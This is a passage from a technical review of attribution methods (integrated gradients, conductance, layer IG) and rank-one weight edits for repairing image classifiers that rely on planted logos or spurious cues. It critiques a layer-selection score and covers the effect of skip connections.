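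Hesse and colleagues found that integrated gradients converged at about 128 steps on image classifiers. The sum of the attributions can converge in far fewer steps than their ranking. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides the output change among 16,384 paths through a network. On 1,012 validation images with a black baseline, the sum over all paths was within 1% of the true change at 8 steps, but the list of top paths needed 64 steps to overlap by more than 0.9 with the 512-step list on the vast majority of images. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* uses 10 steps for the hidden layers of ResNet-50, while the language models in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) needed 500 to 1,000. A line along which only a logo fades is shorter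 than one that starts from black and may need fewer steps, unless the prediction flips abruptly along the way.

General error bounds offer limited help. For the kind of sum that Yang and colleagues use, *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* gives a bound that halves whenever the number of steps doubles. The bound assumes that the gradient varies smoothly, but in a ReLU network the gradient jumps.

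In hidden layers, comparing the attributions' total with the change in output also stops being a reliable way to check the number of steps. For ordinary integrated gradients, *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the mismatch between the two is exactly the numerical error of the sum. With endpoint-difference attribution, the mismatch also includes the covariances, which can partly cancel the numerical error. In the example, the two-point total of 1.25 is closer to the true gap of 1 than the exact integral of 0.67 is, so anyone who checked the totals would choose the cruder sum. It is safer to add points until the attributions stop changing, because any remaining mismatch then comes from the formula.

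Another option is to define the attributions so that they always satisfy completeness. *IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a language model's output probability among its layers, credits each step with the actual change in output during that step, so the credits add up to the total change with any number of steps, even one. A matching total is therefore not evidence that the attributions are accurate. The method also leaves out a layer's effect through the layers above it, and that effect is most of what matters for a repair.

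### Images the network never saw

Each point on the line between the two inputs is an image made by blending them. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) argues that these blends often look unnatural, so the attributions can depend on how the model behaves in regions where it learned nothing.

This objection is weaker than usual for the planted logos. Yang and colleagues blend each logo half and half with the photo beneath, so its visibility is 50%. Moving along the line lowers the visibility steadily, to 25% at the halfway point and 0% at the clean photo. Every image along the way is an ordinary photo with a fainter logo, which is much closer to the training data than a photo dimmed towards black.

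One of their experiments gives a rough idea of where along the line the prediction flips. They trained a network on logos at four levels of visibility from 30% to 100%. Before any repair, it gave the target label to 95% of the test images with the logo at 30%, about the same as at 50%. On a line that fades the logo from 50% to 0%, 30% visibility is 40% of the way along, so for most images the flip comes later than that. The sum's halfway point may or may not fall on the steep part. The other networks were trained at only one level of visibility and could flip earlier.

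The best evidence that blended inputs can mislead integrated gradients comes from chemistry. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 networks that each recognise one group of atoms in a molecule, and set the weights by hand instead of training them. The networks made no mistakes on millions of real molecules. The researchers therefore know which atoms each network uses, so any explanation that credits other atoms is wrong. With the better of two designs for the final stage, integrated gradients ranked the right atoms first in every molecule tested for 11 of the 14 networks, and each of the six other methods did so for far fewer networks.

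In one exception, integrated gradients assigned a higher attribution to a carbon atom outside the group than to some of the atoms in it. Fading in this carbon alone never changed the output. But the integration line fades in all the atoms at once from an empty baseline, and shortly before the network reaches its decision threshold, adding a little more of this carbon briefly raises the output. Integrated gradients includes those gradients in its total. For one group of atoms, errors of this kind affected about 15% of molecules. The researchers then rewrote another network to include redundant calculations involving neighbouring atoms. Its predictions on real molecules were identical to the original's, but some of the attribution shifted to the neighbours.

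In a sense the attributions were accurate about the function, which does respond to that carbon when the molecule is partly faded in, but no real molecule is in that state. The same could happen with a hidden feature that affects the output only while a logo is faint. Matuszek and colleagues claim only that such errors can occur, since hand-built networks can't show how common the errors are in trained networks.

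### Other routes between the two inputs

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the straight line, mostly to make pixel attributions less noisy. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that all of them keep the axioms of integrated gradients except possibly symmetry, which requires two interchangeable features with equal values to receive equal attributions. The overviews in *FRInGe* (2026) and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describe what each route is meant to fix. The last column of the table covers how each route would suit a clean and a corrupted photo.

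| Method | Route | Problem it addresses | Difficulty with a pair of photos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guided IG | Moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first | Noise from steep or saturated stretches | The logo disappears in fragments |
| Blur IG | Sharpens a heavily blurred copy of the photo | Artificial baselines such as a black picture | It starts from the blurred copy, not the corrupted photo |
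| Manifold IG | Follows a curve through the internal space of an image-generating model | Unnatural images along the way | The generating model may not reproduce the logo |
| Geodesic IG | Takes the shortest route under a distance based on the network's own gradients | Unstable gradients on the straight line | Each pair needs its own search |
| Denoising Diffusion Path | Turns random noise into an image step by step | Unnatural images along the way | It starts from noise and may miss the clean photo |

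Some of these paths are unsuitable because of their endpoints. To explain the difference in a model's predictions for two particular photos, a path must start at one photo and end at the other. Blur IG explains a different change in output, and according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, its attributions belong to levels of blur and no longer add up over the original pixels. Kavak and Wachinger point out that the diffusion path is not guaranteed to end at the input. Manifold IG runs between encoded versions of the endpoints, and an encoder trained on few logos could easily remove one.

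Guided IG and Geodesic IG keep both photos, but they use the network under study to choose the route between them. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* argues that the route should depend only on the data, and approximates such a route with a model that transports one distribution of images into another. This argument has some force for repairs. If the route depends on the network, each edit also changes the route, which makes the layer scores from before and after harder to compare.

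*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* keeps the straight line but changes how much each part of it counts, by averaging the attributions over several baselines placed along the line. This generally breaks completeness. With evenly spread baselines, the total attribution falls short of the gap by the average output on the line minus the output at its start.

Changing the path does not repair Lemma 3, because the derivation above never assumed a straight line, and hidden features also change at uneven rates along curved paths. Conductance remains complete on any of these paths. For a half-transparent logo, the images in between are close to real ones, so a more elaborate path would add little, and replacing the formula or adding points would help more. A curved path would be more useful for Waterbirds, where a clean counterpart needs the same bird against another background, and the image halfway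 along the straight line would show the bird against a blend of the two backgrounds.

### When the clean photo differs in more than the cue

A better path between the two inputs cannot make up for a bad endpoint. With planted logos, the endpoints are perfect because the researchers have the photo from before they added the logo. They had no patch-free originals of the skin photographs, so they covered each patch by hand with copied skin. The copied skin can differ in texture and lighting, and perhaps leave a visible edge.

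Let x₀ be the photograph as it would have looked without the patch. Nobody has this image, but it splits the measured gap into two parts:

f(x) − f(x̃) = [f(x₀) − f(x̃)] + [f(x) − f(x₀)].

The first bracket is the effect of the coloured patch, and the second is the effect of removing it imperfectly. Integrated gradients, conductance and every other complete method divide up the sum of the two, so the attributions don't separate one effect from the other. For instance, a visible seam would mainly activate the early layers that detect edges, and could make one of them look responsible for a failure that arises elsewhere.

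One could estimate the second bracket by copying skin in the same way onto photographs that never had a patch and measuring how much the output moves. One could also clean the same photograph several times with different pieces of skin and check whether the method keeps choosing the same layer. Yang and colleagues report neither test. Their repair, which used ten hand-cleaned pairs, reduced the difference in accuracy between images with and without patches from 26 percentage points to 1.5, while a repair that always edited the final layer reduced it to 4.5. Imperfect counterparts can evidently be good enough for a repair, but we can't tell from these figures whether the seams affected the choice of layer.

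The difficulty grows with the size of the cue. Replacing the background of a Waterbirds photo changes most of the image, and each candidate background produces a different gap. The clean version might also remove too little. If a photo contains two misleading cues and either is enough to cause the error, removing one barely changes the output, leaving little gap to attribute.

### Failures with no clean counterpart

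Often only the input that went wrong is available. Yang and colleagues emphasise that their method needs just one pair of images and no exact outline of the trigger, but it still needs both images, and they leave automatic cleaning to future work. A generative model can sometimes supply the missing image, like the healthy versions of medical scans that Geiger and colleagues compare with diseased ones. Anything else the generator changes then becomes part of the difference between the two inputs.

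Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, try to do without the clean image. They study robots that act on camera images and written instructions, and ask how much the risk of failure would fall if a given disturbance, such as fog or dim light, were absent. Detecting the disturbance does not answer this, because failure rates differ between disturbances. In their simulations, one robot model failed in 96% of episodes with a shifted camera view and 39% with a changed table.

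They train a separate model on 2,500 simulated episodes per robot model, with labels for the disturbances and the outcome. It encodes each image as a description of the scene plus one block of numbers for each of six known disturbances. To estimate the effect of removing the fog, it sets the fog block to zero, leaves the rest unchanged and predicts the risk again. For the robot model OpenVLA, these estimates differed from the measured reduction in risk by about 0.10 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The errors of three general-purpose vision-language models ranged from 0.21 to 0.31. The two-cue problem recurs for several pairs of disturbances, where the estimated benefit of removing both was far larger than the sum of the separate benefits.

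The approach only covers disturbances that somebody has labelled in advance, so it would miss a logo that nobody knows about. It also removes the fog only from the separate model's description of the image, so the network that controls the robot never processes a clean input. Sobolewski and colleagues can estimate how large the gap would be, but they have no clean layer features to use as the other endpoint of the line.

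## Turning a layer's attributions into a score

If completeness holds, the attributions in every layer that carries the whole signal add up to the same prediction gap, so totals can't rank these layers. Endpoint-difference attributions give different totals in different layers, but only because the formula omits covariances, so ranking layers by these totals would rank them by the size of the formula's error.

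Yang and colleagues instead score a layer by how its attributions are spread over its features. They multiply the vector of attributions by a second vector, which describes the inputs that a weight edit in that layer would respond to, and use the norm of the result as the score. Whether this score makes sense depends on how the edit works.

### The rank-one edit

Bau, Liu and colleagues developed the edit for image generators in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020). They wanted to change one rule in a trained network, for example to make a generator of church photos draw trees where it used to draw domes. They treat the weight matrix W of a single layer as a memory. The features entering the layer at one position of the image are a key, k, and the output v = Wk is the value stored under that key.

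Many weight matrices would assign a new value v\* to a chosen key k\*. Bau and colleagues look for the one that does the least damage to everything else in the memory. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the existing keys, and V the matrix of their values. If training has already made the squared error of the memory as small as possible, the old weights satisfy WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Requiring W′k\* = v\* as well adds one term, with an unknown vector Λ:

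W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ.

Subtracting the old equation from the new one, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives the edit:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

The added matrix is a column times a row, which is what "rank one" means. For any input k, the edit changes the layer's output by Λ times the single number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. The row C⁻¹k\* thus determines how strongly each input triggers the edit, and the column Λ determines what the edit adds to the output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the same edit to change facts in a language model, such as moving the Space Needle to Paris. They give Λ in closed form:

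Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The matrix C records how strongly ordinary inputs use each feature and which features tend to occur together. Its inverse makes the edit rely less on heavily used features. Suppose a layer has only two input features, one for scaly texture, which is large in many photos, and one for the logo, which is nearly always zero. Let C have 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the corrupted photo has the key k\* = (1, 1) and the clean photo has the key (1, 0), then C⁻¹k\* is (0.01, 1). An edit that makes the full correction on the corrupted photo makes only 1% of it on the clean one. If the edit used k\* itself as its direction, the clean photo would receive half of the correction.

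Bau and colleagues tested this protection on the church generator. With the direction fixed, the edit turned 49% of dome pixels into trees and hardly altered the rest of the images, with a perceptual distance of 0.03 from the originals. When they optimised the same layer's weights without this constraint, the edit converted 41% of dome pixels and the distance rose to 0.45.

The closed form for Λ applies only to a linear layer. For a layer that includes a nonlinear function, Bau and colleagues keep the direction C⁻¹k\* and search for Λ by gradient descent. In practice, they update the weights without constraint and project them back onto the allowed direction every ten steps. Yang and colleagues project at the same interval.

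Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, applied the edit to classifiers. They take the keys from an altered photo and the values from the original, so that the layer responds to the altered object as it does to the original. In one case, which closely resembles the pasted logo, a handwritten note reading "iPod" on a teapot or a mug made the image classifier CLIP label the object an iPod. The researchers took one photo with the word on it, covered the word with a white patch to make the clean version, and edited the last layer. This corrected all the errors in their small test set. Yang and colleagues set up their repair the same way, with k\* from the corrupted photo and v\* from the clean one.

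### Why one pair of photos might be enough

Yang and colleagues expect a repair to need very few examples because the network already computes the right features when the logo is absent, so the edit only has to attach those features to a different key. They contrast this with adapting a classifier to a kind of image it has never seen, and give two formal arguments for the difference.

If k\* lies outside the span of the stored keys (all linear combinations of those keys), C⁻¹k\* contains a leftover component, which Yang and colleagues say disrupts the stored associations. In a repair, the training data included corrupted photos, so k\* is one of the stored keys and C⁻¹k\* has no leftover component.

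The algebra doesn't support this. A leftover component is perpendicular to every stored key, so writing along it changes none of their values. Bau and colleagues describe a key perpendicular to all the others as the easiest kind to add. The problem also can't arise when C has an ordinary inverse, because the stored keys then span the whole space. Adding k\* to the stored keys then shortens C⁻¹k\* without changing its direction, and the closed-form Λ grows to compensate, so the edit stays exactly the same. In the two-feature example, C⁻¹k\* changes from (0.01, 1) to about (0.005, 0.5). Separately, a leftover component could still affect new photos whose keys point partly along it.

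The other argument is about sample size. Yang and colleagues assume that the error in estimating a key for an unfamiliar kind of image is at most δ/m after m examples, where δ measures how variable those images are. Guaranteeing an error below ε² then takes δ/ε² examples, or 100 if δ is 1 and ε is 0.1. In a repair, they argue, both photos are in the training set, so the error at the key goes to zero as the training error does. But δ/m is only an upper bound on the error, so fewer examples might be enough. The argument about repairs also assumes that the training loss directly penalises distance from the desired features, and it applies only to the photos in the training set, not to other photos with the same logo.

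Santurkar and colleagues found that one example was often enough to adapt a classifier to unfamiliar images, a task that should require many. To help an ImageNet classifier recognise vehicles on snowy roads, they edited it with one photo of a police van whose road they had covered in snow texture. Its error rate also fell on real photos of other vehicles, such as school buses and fire engines. In a larger set of tests, edits without the rank-one restriction corrected far fewer errors, probably because the weights could then fit the details of the few examples. A rank-one edit has little capacity to do that. If the logo produces much the same key in every photo, correcting one photo does much to correct the rest.

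### How much an edit would reduce the gap

The best layer to edit is not always the last. When Yang and colleagues edited eight layers of ResNet-18 one at a time, the layer with the best result changed with the dataset and with the type of failure. To compare layers, they imagine making only a small fraction η of the edit in layer l. The gap then becomes

gap − η·G_l + smaller terms,

where G_l is the rate at which the gap starts to shrink. They call it the first-order decrease coefficient. A positive G_l means that the edit begins by closing the gap, and a negative one means that it begins by widening it.

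Yang and colleagues leave G_l in this general form, but the chain rule takes it further. Take a linear layer with a single key per photo, k\* for the corrupted photo and k for the clean one, and write d for C⁻¹k\*. As before, g(0) and g(1) are the gradients of the output with respect to the layer's features on the corrupted and clean photos, and h(0) and h(1) are the features themselves. The edit shifts the features by ηΛ(dᵀk\*) on the corrupted photo and by ηΛ(dᵀk) on the clean one, so

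G_l = (dᵀk\*) · (g(0)·Λ) − (dᵀk) · (g(1)·Λ).

If C does its job, dᵀk is close to zero and the clean photo hardly changes. Only the part for the corrupted photo remains. Since v\* is h(1) and Wk\* is h(0), putting in the closed form for Λ leaves

G_l ≈ Σⱼ gⱼ(0) · (hⱼ(1) − hⱼ(0)).

This is a total of attributions. It differs from the endpoint-difference total only in using the gradient at the corrupted photo instead of the average gradient along the line.

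That gradient can mislead, for the same reason that motivated integrated gradients. In the earlier example with f = h², where h goes from 0 to 1, the gradient at the corrupted end is zero, so G_l is zero. A tiny edit there has almost no effect, but a complete edit that sets h to 1 closes the gap. Averaged gradients would predict the effect of a complete edit better. The most suitable average comes from activation-space layer IG, because gradually increasing the edit moves a linear layer's features in a straight line from h(0) to h(1).

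But activation-space layer IG is complete, so its total is the same in every layer without a bypass, and so is the predicted effect of a perfect edit. This is because replacing a layer's features on the corrupted photo with those from the clean photo, and leaving everything else alone, would produce the clean output whichever layer we chose. Layers must differ in editability because real edits fall short of this perfect replacement. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so one rank-one edit has to work for thousands of keys that may need different corrections. The edit can also change the model's output on the clean photo and on unrelated images, or fail to work on other photos with the logo. A good score would measure these shortfalls.

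### From the expected reduction to the score

The score that Yang and colleagues propose is

‖M(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ‖_F,

where M is the layer's list of endpoint-difference attributions. Multiplying a column by a row gives a table with an entry for every pair of an output feature and an input feature. The Frobenius norm, written ‖·‖_F, squares all the entries, adds them up and takes the square root.

With one attribution per output feature, each entry is one number from M times one number from C⁻¹k\*. The sum of squares then splits into two factors, and the score is simply

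‖M‖ × ‖C⁻¹k\*‖,

the length of the attribution list times the length of the edit's input direction. Although Yang and colleagues describe the product as a projection of the attributions onto the direction of the repair, only the two lengths matter. Turning either vector to point somewhere else would leave the score unchanged.

Their argument for the score begins with the fact that an edit moves a layer's weights along C⁻¹k\*. But C⁻¹k\* only determines which inputs the edit affects. The effect on the gap also depends on Λ, the change the edit makes to the layer's output, and the score doesn't include Λ. If Λ were perpendicular to the gradient, a small edit would have no effect on the corrupted photo's output, however high the layer scored.

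Yang and colleagues then correctly use the chain rule to express the effect of a small edit through the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's features. They add that integrated gradients summarise exactly this gradient along the path, but this is only loosely true, because M holds averaged gradients already multiplied by the changes in the features. For a linear layer, those changes are proportional to the closed-form Λ, so M does contain the missing information. Adding up the entries of M would use this information, but taking the length of M discards it.

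Suppose one layer has the attributions 7 and 5, and another has 40 and −28. Both total 12, so an edit that moved the features to their clean values should close the gap by about the same amount in either layer. But the attribution vectors have lengths 8.6 and 48.8. With equal directions, the second layer would score more than five times as high, only because its features have opposing effects on the output.

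The length also depends on the number of features. If a total of 12 is spread evenly over the 25,000 features of ResNet-18's last convolutional layer, the list has a Euclidean length of 0.076. Over the 200,000 features of an early layer, the length is 0.027. The length therefore reflects both concentration and cancellation, and neither has an obvious link to how well an edit would work.

Yang and colleagues state that the score correlates with the absolute value of G_l under a local linear approximation, and conclude that a higher score means a larger reduction in the gap. This doesn't follow, because a strongly negative G_l also has a large absolute value, but it means the edit widens the gap. They also don't derive the correlation. They call the score a proxy, which is fair. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues used the same formula in an earlier preprint, *Dynamic Model Editing for Efficient Correction*,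 but justified it by Lemma 3 and the direction of the edit, without mentioning G_l.

G_l is easy to compute exactly without attributions, so a proxy for it isn't worth having. One backward pass per photo gives the gradient of the gap with respect to every layer's weights. G_l is then the negative of the sum of the entry-by-entry products of layer l's gradient and its proposed edit Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. This requires a Λ for each layer, from either the closed form or a short search.

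One can also choose the layer by trying the edit in each one instead of predicting which will work. In one experiment, Bau and colleagues ran the optimisation separately in each layer and kept the sixth, which came closest to the target. In their larger tests, Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer by its performance on validation images. They report that each edit took a little over a minute on a graphics card that was already several years old. At that rate, trying all eight layers of the ResNet-18 would take about ten minutes. However, trial edits require enough photos with the logo to judge the results, while the score requires only one pair.

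### The rescaling test

The factor ‖C⁻¹k\*‖ is also problematic because it depends on the units of a layer's input. Yang and colleagues do not examine this, but it follows from their definitions.

Take a layer whose input features come out of a ReLU. Multiply the weights and biases that produce those features by 10. Because the factor is positive, it passes through the ReLU, and all the features become ten times as large. Now divide the layer's own weights by 10. Its output is the same as before for every possible image, and so is the output of the whole network. The quantities in the score change as follows:

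| Quantity | After rescaling |
| --- | --- |
| Input features, including k\* | 10 times as large |
| Weights W | One tenth |
| Output features and their attributions M | Unchanged |
| C = KKᵀ | 100 times as large |
| C⁻¹k\* | One tenth |
| k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* | Unchanged |
| Λ in closed form | Unchanged |
| Layer score | One tenth |

The rescaling changes the score but not the effect of the edit. The matrix Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ is now ten times smaller, but so are the weights it modifies, and the keys it acts on are ten times larger. The edited network therefore gives the same output for every image as it would have without the rescaling.

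Rescaling a layer's input can change which layer the method picks. If two layers score 5 and 3, rescaling the input of the higher-scoring layer can lower its score to 0.5 and leave the other at 3. The method would then edit the other layer, although the network still computes the same function and every possible edit has the same effect as before.

A similar rescaling works in ResNets, which use batch normalisation, a step that standardises each feature and then applies a learned scale and shift. Multiplying that scale and shift by 10 enlarges the features entering a block's second convolution, and dividing that convolution's weights by 10 undoes the effect.

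When gradient descent finds Λ, the scale of the input can affect a real edit. A plain gradient step on the rescaled weights moves the layer's output 100 times as far as the same step on the original weights. With a fixed learning rate and number of steps, the layer would become easier to edit even though its score fell.

The number of keys also affects the score. C is a sum over keys, and a convolutional layer has one key for every position in every image. An early layer of ResNet-18 with 56 × 56 positions has 64 times as many keys as a late layer with 7 × 7. If the keys were similar in size, C⁻¹k\* would be 64 times shorter in the early layer, making a late layer much more likely to be chosen. Dividing C by the number of keys removes this effect without changing the edit. Meng and colleagues describe their C as an estimate of the uncentred covariance, which is an average over keys, but Yang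 and colleagues write it as a sum.

If C is an average, replacing ‖C⁻¹k\*‖ with the square root of k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* would make the score pass the rescaling test. This square root measures how unusual the corrupted photo's key is among the keys of ordinary images, and the closed-form edit disturbs the stored values less when the key is more unusual. The new score would therefore reflect possible side effects better, but it would still use the length of M, so it would not estimate G_l.

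The score may still work on ordinary trained networks. Yang and colleagues report that it usually picks the best layer or one of the best three. Training may keep the scales of different layers close enough that the rest of the formula determines which layer is picked. If so, the score could fail on another network that behaves the same way but represents its features differently.

### A second formula in the supplement

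The supplement to the paper gives a different way of combining the attributions with C. There, Yang and colleagues write that they map the attributions as

M\* = ZM, with Z = C^(−1/2).

Z is a whitening matrix. Multiplying the keys by Z removes the correlations between features and gives them all the same strength. Bau and colleagues had a user select several keys in different images, then used Z to condense them into a few directions for an edit. The dimensions matched because C describes keys and they applied Z to keys.

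Z and M can't always be multiplied, because their dimensions may not match. In a layer with 256 input features and 512 output features, Z is a 256 by 256 matrix, while M has 512 attributions at each position. The product exists if M instead lists the attributions of the features entering the layer. The score would then give more weight to attributions on features that ordinary images rarely use, which is sensible when the cue is a rare logo. It would also depend on which features receive the attributions, not only on the length of the list.

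However, k\* no longer appears in the formula, so the score isn't tied to the particular edit. It also fails the rescaling test. Multiplying the input features by 10 leaves their attributions unchanged, because the gradients shrink as the features grow, but it divides both Z and the score by 10.

The main text and the supplement therefore define two scores that can rank layers differently. According to the supplement, the researchers located layers with ZM, but the main text and the algorithm use the product with C⁻¹k\*. Anyone repeating the experiments should try both.

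### Locating, editing and locating again

Yang and colleagues put the score inside a loop, their Algorithm 1. It takes a model, a clean and a corrupted photo, a target for the prediction gap and a budget for the loss of overall accuracy. It then goes through these steps:

1. Score every layer and select the one with the highest score.
2. Edit that layer for a set number of epochs, moving its output on the corrupted photo towards its output on the clean one.
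3. Measure the edited model's loss of accuracy on ordinary labelled data, and its remaining prediction gap.
4. If the loss is within the budget, keep the edited model. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Start again with the new scores, unless the gap has reached its target or the loss has exceeded the budget.

Rescoring the layers after every edit makes sense because editing one layer changes the features of all the layers above it and the gradients of those below. The layer that scored highest at first may need little correction after one round. Yang and colleagues call the version with rescoring dynamic and compare it with a static version that always edits the final layer.

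For planted triggers, they allowed accuracy to fall by 3 percentage points and set the target gap at 0.1%. They allowed a loss of 7 points for the spurious correlations they had created and 5 points for the skin photographs, with a target gap of 1% for both. They describe the target gap as a difference in accuracy, which can only be measured over a set of images, but the algorithm computes the gap from the outputs for one pair of photos.

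Step 3 of the printed algorithm compares the edited model with the latest accepted model, not with the original, so losses that are each within the accuracy budget can together exceed it. With a budget of 3 points, accuracy could fall from 69% to 66.5% in one round and to 64% in the next, a total loss of 5 points. Using the original accuracy as the reference in every round would make the budget apply to the whole repair.

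The loop runs only while f(x) − f(x̃) is above the target. With a spurious correlation, this gap is usually negative for the correct class, so the loop would stop before the first edit. Using the absolute value of the gap solves this. An implementation also needs a limit on the number of rounds, because the loop would run forever if an edit neither reduced accuracy nor changed the gap.

A poor choice of layer can end the repair early. If editing the highest-scoring layer lowers accuracy too much, the algorithm discards the edit and returns the last accepted model. It never tries the second-highest-scoring layer, even though it has already computed that layer's score and editing it might have kept the drop in accuracy within the allowed loss. Trying the next layer after a failed edit would make the repair depend less on which layer scores highest.

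The loop also needs more data than the single pair of photos. Estimating C requires the layer's keys on many ordinary images (Santurkar and colleagues used their entire test set), and checking the budget requires ordinary images with correct labels. These images don't need cleaned counterparts, so the algorithm still saves manual work, but someone with only the model and one pair of photos could not run it.

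## Skip connections and dividing the gap among layers

The layer scores compare attributions from different layers on the assumption that each layer carries the whole prediction gap. But the ResNets and EfficientNets that Yang and colleagues repaired contain skip connections, which carry part of the signal around some layers. A bypassed layer can account only for the part of the gap that passes through it, even if we compute conductance using a sum with very small steps.

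### When a layer carries the whole gap

A layer's attributions are guaranteed to add up to the whole gap only if every route from the input to the output passes through that layer. The proof for conductance relies on this condition because Dhamdhere and colleagues apply the chain rule to that layer's features alone. If a pixel can also affect the output by a route that bypasses the layer, the sum is missing a term.

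*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* gives the general rule that the conductances over any cut add up to the gap. A cut is a set of features that together block every route through the network. Each layer is a cut in a network without skip connections, but a layer that a skip connection bypasses forms a cut only together with the values on that connection.

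Skip connections solved a practical problem in training deep networks. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain network with 34 layers made more errors on ImageNet than one with 18 layers, 28.5% against 27.9%. With skip connections, the deeper network's error fell to 25.0%. In the 18- and 34-layer versions of these networks, which they called ResNets, each block has a branch of two convolutions, and the skip connection adds the block's input to the branch's output before the block's last ReLU.

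For example, suppose a block's input is a single number h, its branch computes b(h) = 2h, and the block's output, h + b(h), is also the network's output. If h is 0 for the corrupted photo and 1 for the clean one, the gap is 3.

| Where we read the features | Change | Gradient of the output | Total attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block's input | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Branch, before the addition | 2 | 1 | 2 |
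| Skip connection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Block's output, after the addition | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The branch carries 2 and the skip connection carries 1. This block is linear, so endpoint-difference attribution, conductance and activation-space layer IG all give the branch 2. The branch's features don't include the skip connection, so changing the formula or adding points on the line cannot recover the missing 1.

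The bypass also limits how much a repair to the branch can fix. Suppose an edit makes the branch output its clean value of 2 on the corrupted photo. The skip connection still carries 0, so the network outputs 2 instead of 3. To close the whole gap, the branch would have to output 3, which it doesn't do even on the clean photo. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that a skip connection can weaken or cancel an edit inside a block. In ResNets, they therefore edited only the last convolution before each addition and counted the skip connection as part of that layer's output. The target for the edit is then the clean value of the sum, and the features form a cut.

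Yang and colleagues do not say whether they read a ResNet's features before or after the addition. They count 8 internal layers in ResNet-18 and 16 in ResNet-34, which are the numbers of blocks in those networks. Each block has two convolutions, so they probably used one layer per block, as Santurkar and colleagues did. But Yang and colleagues also describe the layers as convolutional, and a convolution's output is computed before the addition. In EfficientNet-B4, they used 12 layers with 3 × 3 filters. Those filters are in the middle of a block, and most of the blocks have a skip connection, so these layers are unlikely to be cuts.

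This affects the ranking because the score uses the sizes of the attributions. If the features come from inside the branches, a layer can score low simply because most of the signal bypasses it through the skip connection. Kaiming He and colleagues found that the branches of trained ResNets generally had small responses, so this is a realistic concern. Anyone repeating the method can avoid the problem by taking each block's features after the addition.

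### Routes through several blocks

With more than one block, the totals for the branches also overlap. If a second, identical block is added on top of the one in the example, the output becomes 9h, and the gap of 9 divides among four routes: 1 follows both skip connections, 2 passes through the first branch only, 2 through the second branch only, and 4 through both branches. Each branch has a total of 2 + 4 = 6. The two totals add up to 12 rather than 9 because the sum counts the route through both branches twice and leaves out the route along both skip connections.

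*Complete Path Contribution* includes a measurement of this kind on ViT-B/16, an image classifier with 12 blocks. Each block has a skip connection around its 12 attention heads, which are small modules that move information between parts of the image. The researchers picked two blocks at a time and divided the output among routes that pass through the heads of both blocks, one block, or neither. They used the average ImageNet image as the baseline and 512 points on the line. For the class "pill bottle", the totals were within 0.2% of the true change in output.

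For blocks 1 and 10, nearly the whole output came by routes that bypassed the heads of both. For blocks 1 and 5, and for blocks 5 and 10, the largest part went through the heads of block 5 but not those of the other block. The total for routes through the heads of both blocks was small, partly because positive and negative contributions cancelled. The share that bypasses a set of heads can therefore range from modest to almost all of the output, even within one network. These figures are for the whole output on ordinary photos, so the shares could be quite different for a gap caused by a logo.

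### What Captum keeps fixed

In Captum's version of layer IG, any signal that bypasses the chosen layer keeps its value for the clean photo. The total attribution is therefore the clean output minus the output of a mixed run, in which the chosen layer has its corrupted features and the bypassing signal is clean. Activation patching measures the same difference directly. If the layer is a cut, no signal bypasses it, so the mixed run gives the corrupted output and the total is the whole gap.

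In the example, the mixed run has a clean skip value of 1 and a corrupted branch value of 0, so it outputs 1. The total for the branch is 3 − 1 = 2, the same as before. This agreement depends on the example being linear. Suppose the network squares the block's output, so that the gap is 9. The branch's total then depends on what happens to the skip connection:

| Skip connection | Branch's total |
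| --- | --- |
| Stays at its clean value | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Moves along with the branch, as in conductance | 6 |
| Stays at its corrupted value | 4 − 0 = 4 |

Conductance gives the skip connection the remaining 3. With Captum's rule, attributing to the skip connection while the branch stays clean would give it 9 − 4 = 5, and the two totals would add up to 13. Each of Captum's totals correctly measures the effect of corrupting one part of a clean run, but they don't add up to the gap.

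Captum can also report a "convergence delta", which is the total of the attributions minus the full change in output between the two inputs. It is meant to show whether the sum has enough points. For the branch, the delta is 8 − 9 = −1 with any number of points. A delta that settles at a nonzero value usually means that part of the signal bypasses the layer, but a user could easily mistake it for a numerical error and keep adding points.

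### How much of the gap arises at each depth

Dividing the whole gap among one layer's features does not show where in the network the gap arises. In the linear example, the features at the block's input account for the whole gap of 3, and so do the features at its output, so comparing the two totals does not show what the block contributed. To divide the gap among layers, we need to know how large it already is at each depth. The two photos differ by 1 at the block's input and by 3 at its output, so 1 arises before the block and 2 inside it. We can subtract these numbers only because both can be read in the units of the output.

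*IG-Lens* confuses these two kinds of division when it criticises conductance for giving layer totals that don't together add up to the change in output. The conductances in each cut already add up to the whole change, so adding them over eight layers that each form a cut would give eight times that change.

The structure of language models makes it convenient to read the output at each depth. Nearly all are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token. Each layer adds its results to the hidden state through skip connections, so the list stays the same length from the first layer to the last. After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, to get a logit for each possible next token.

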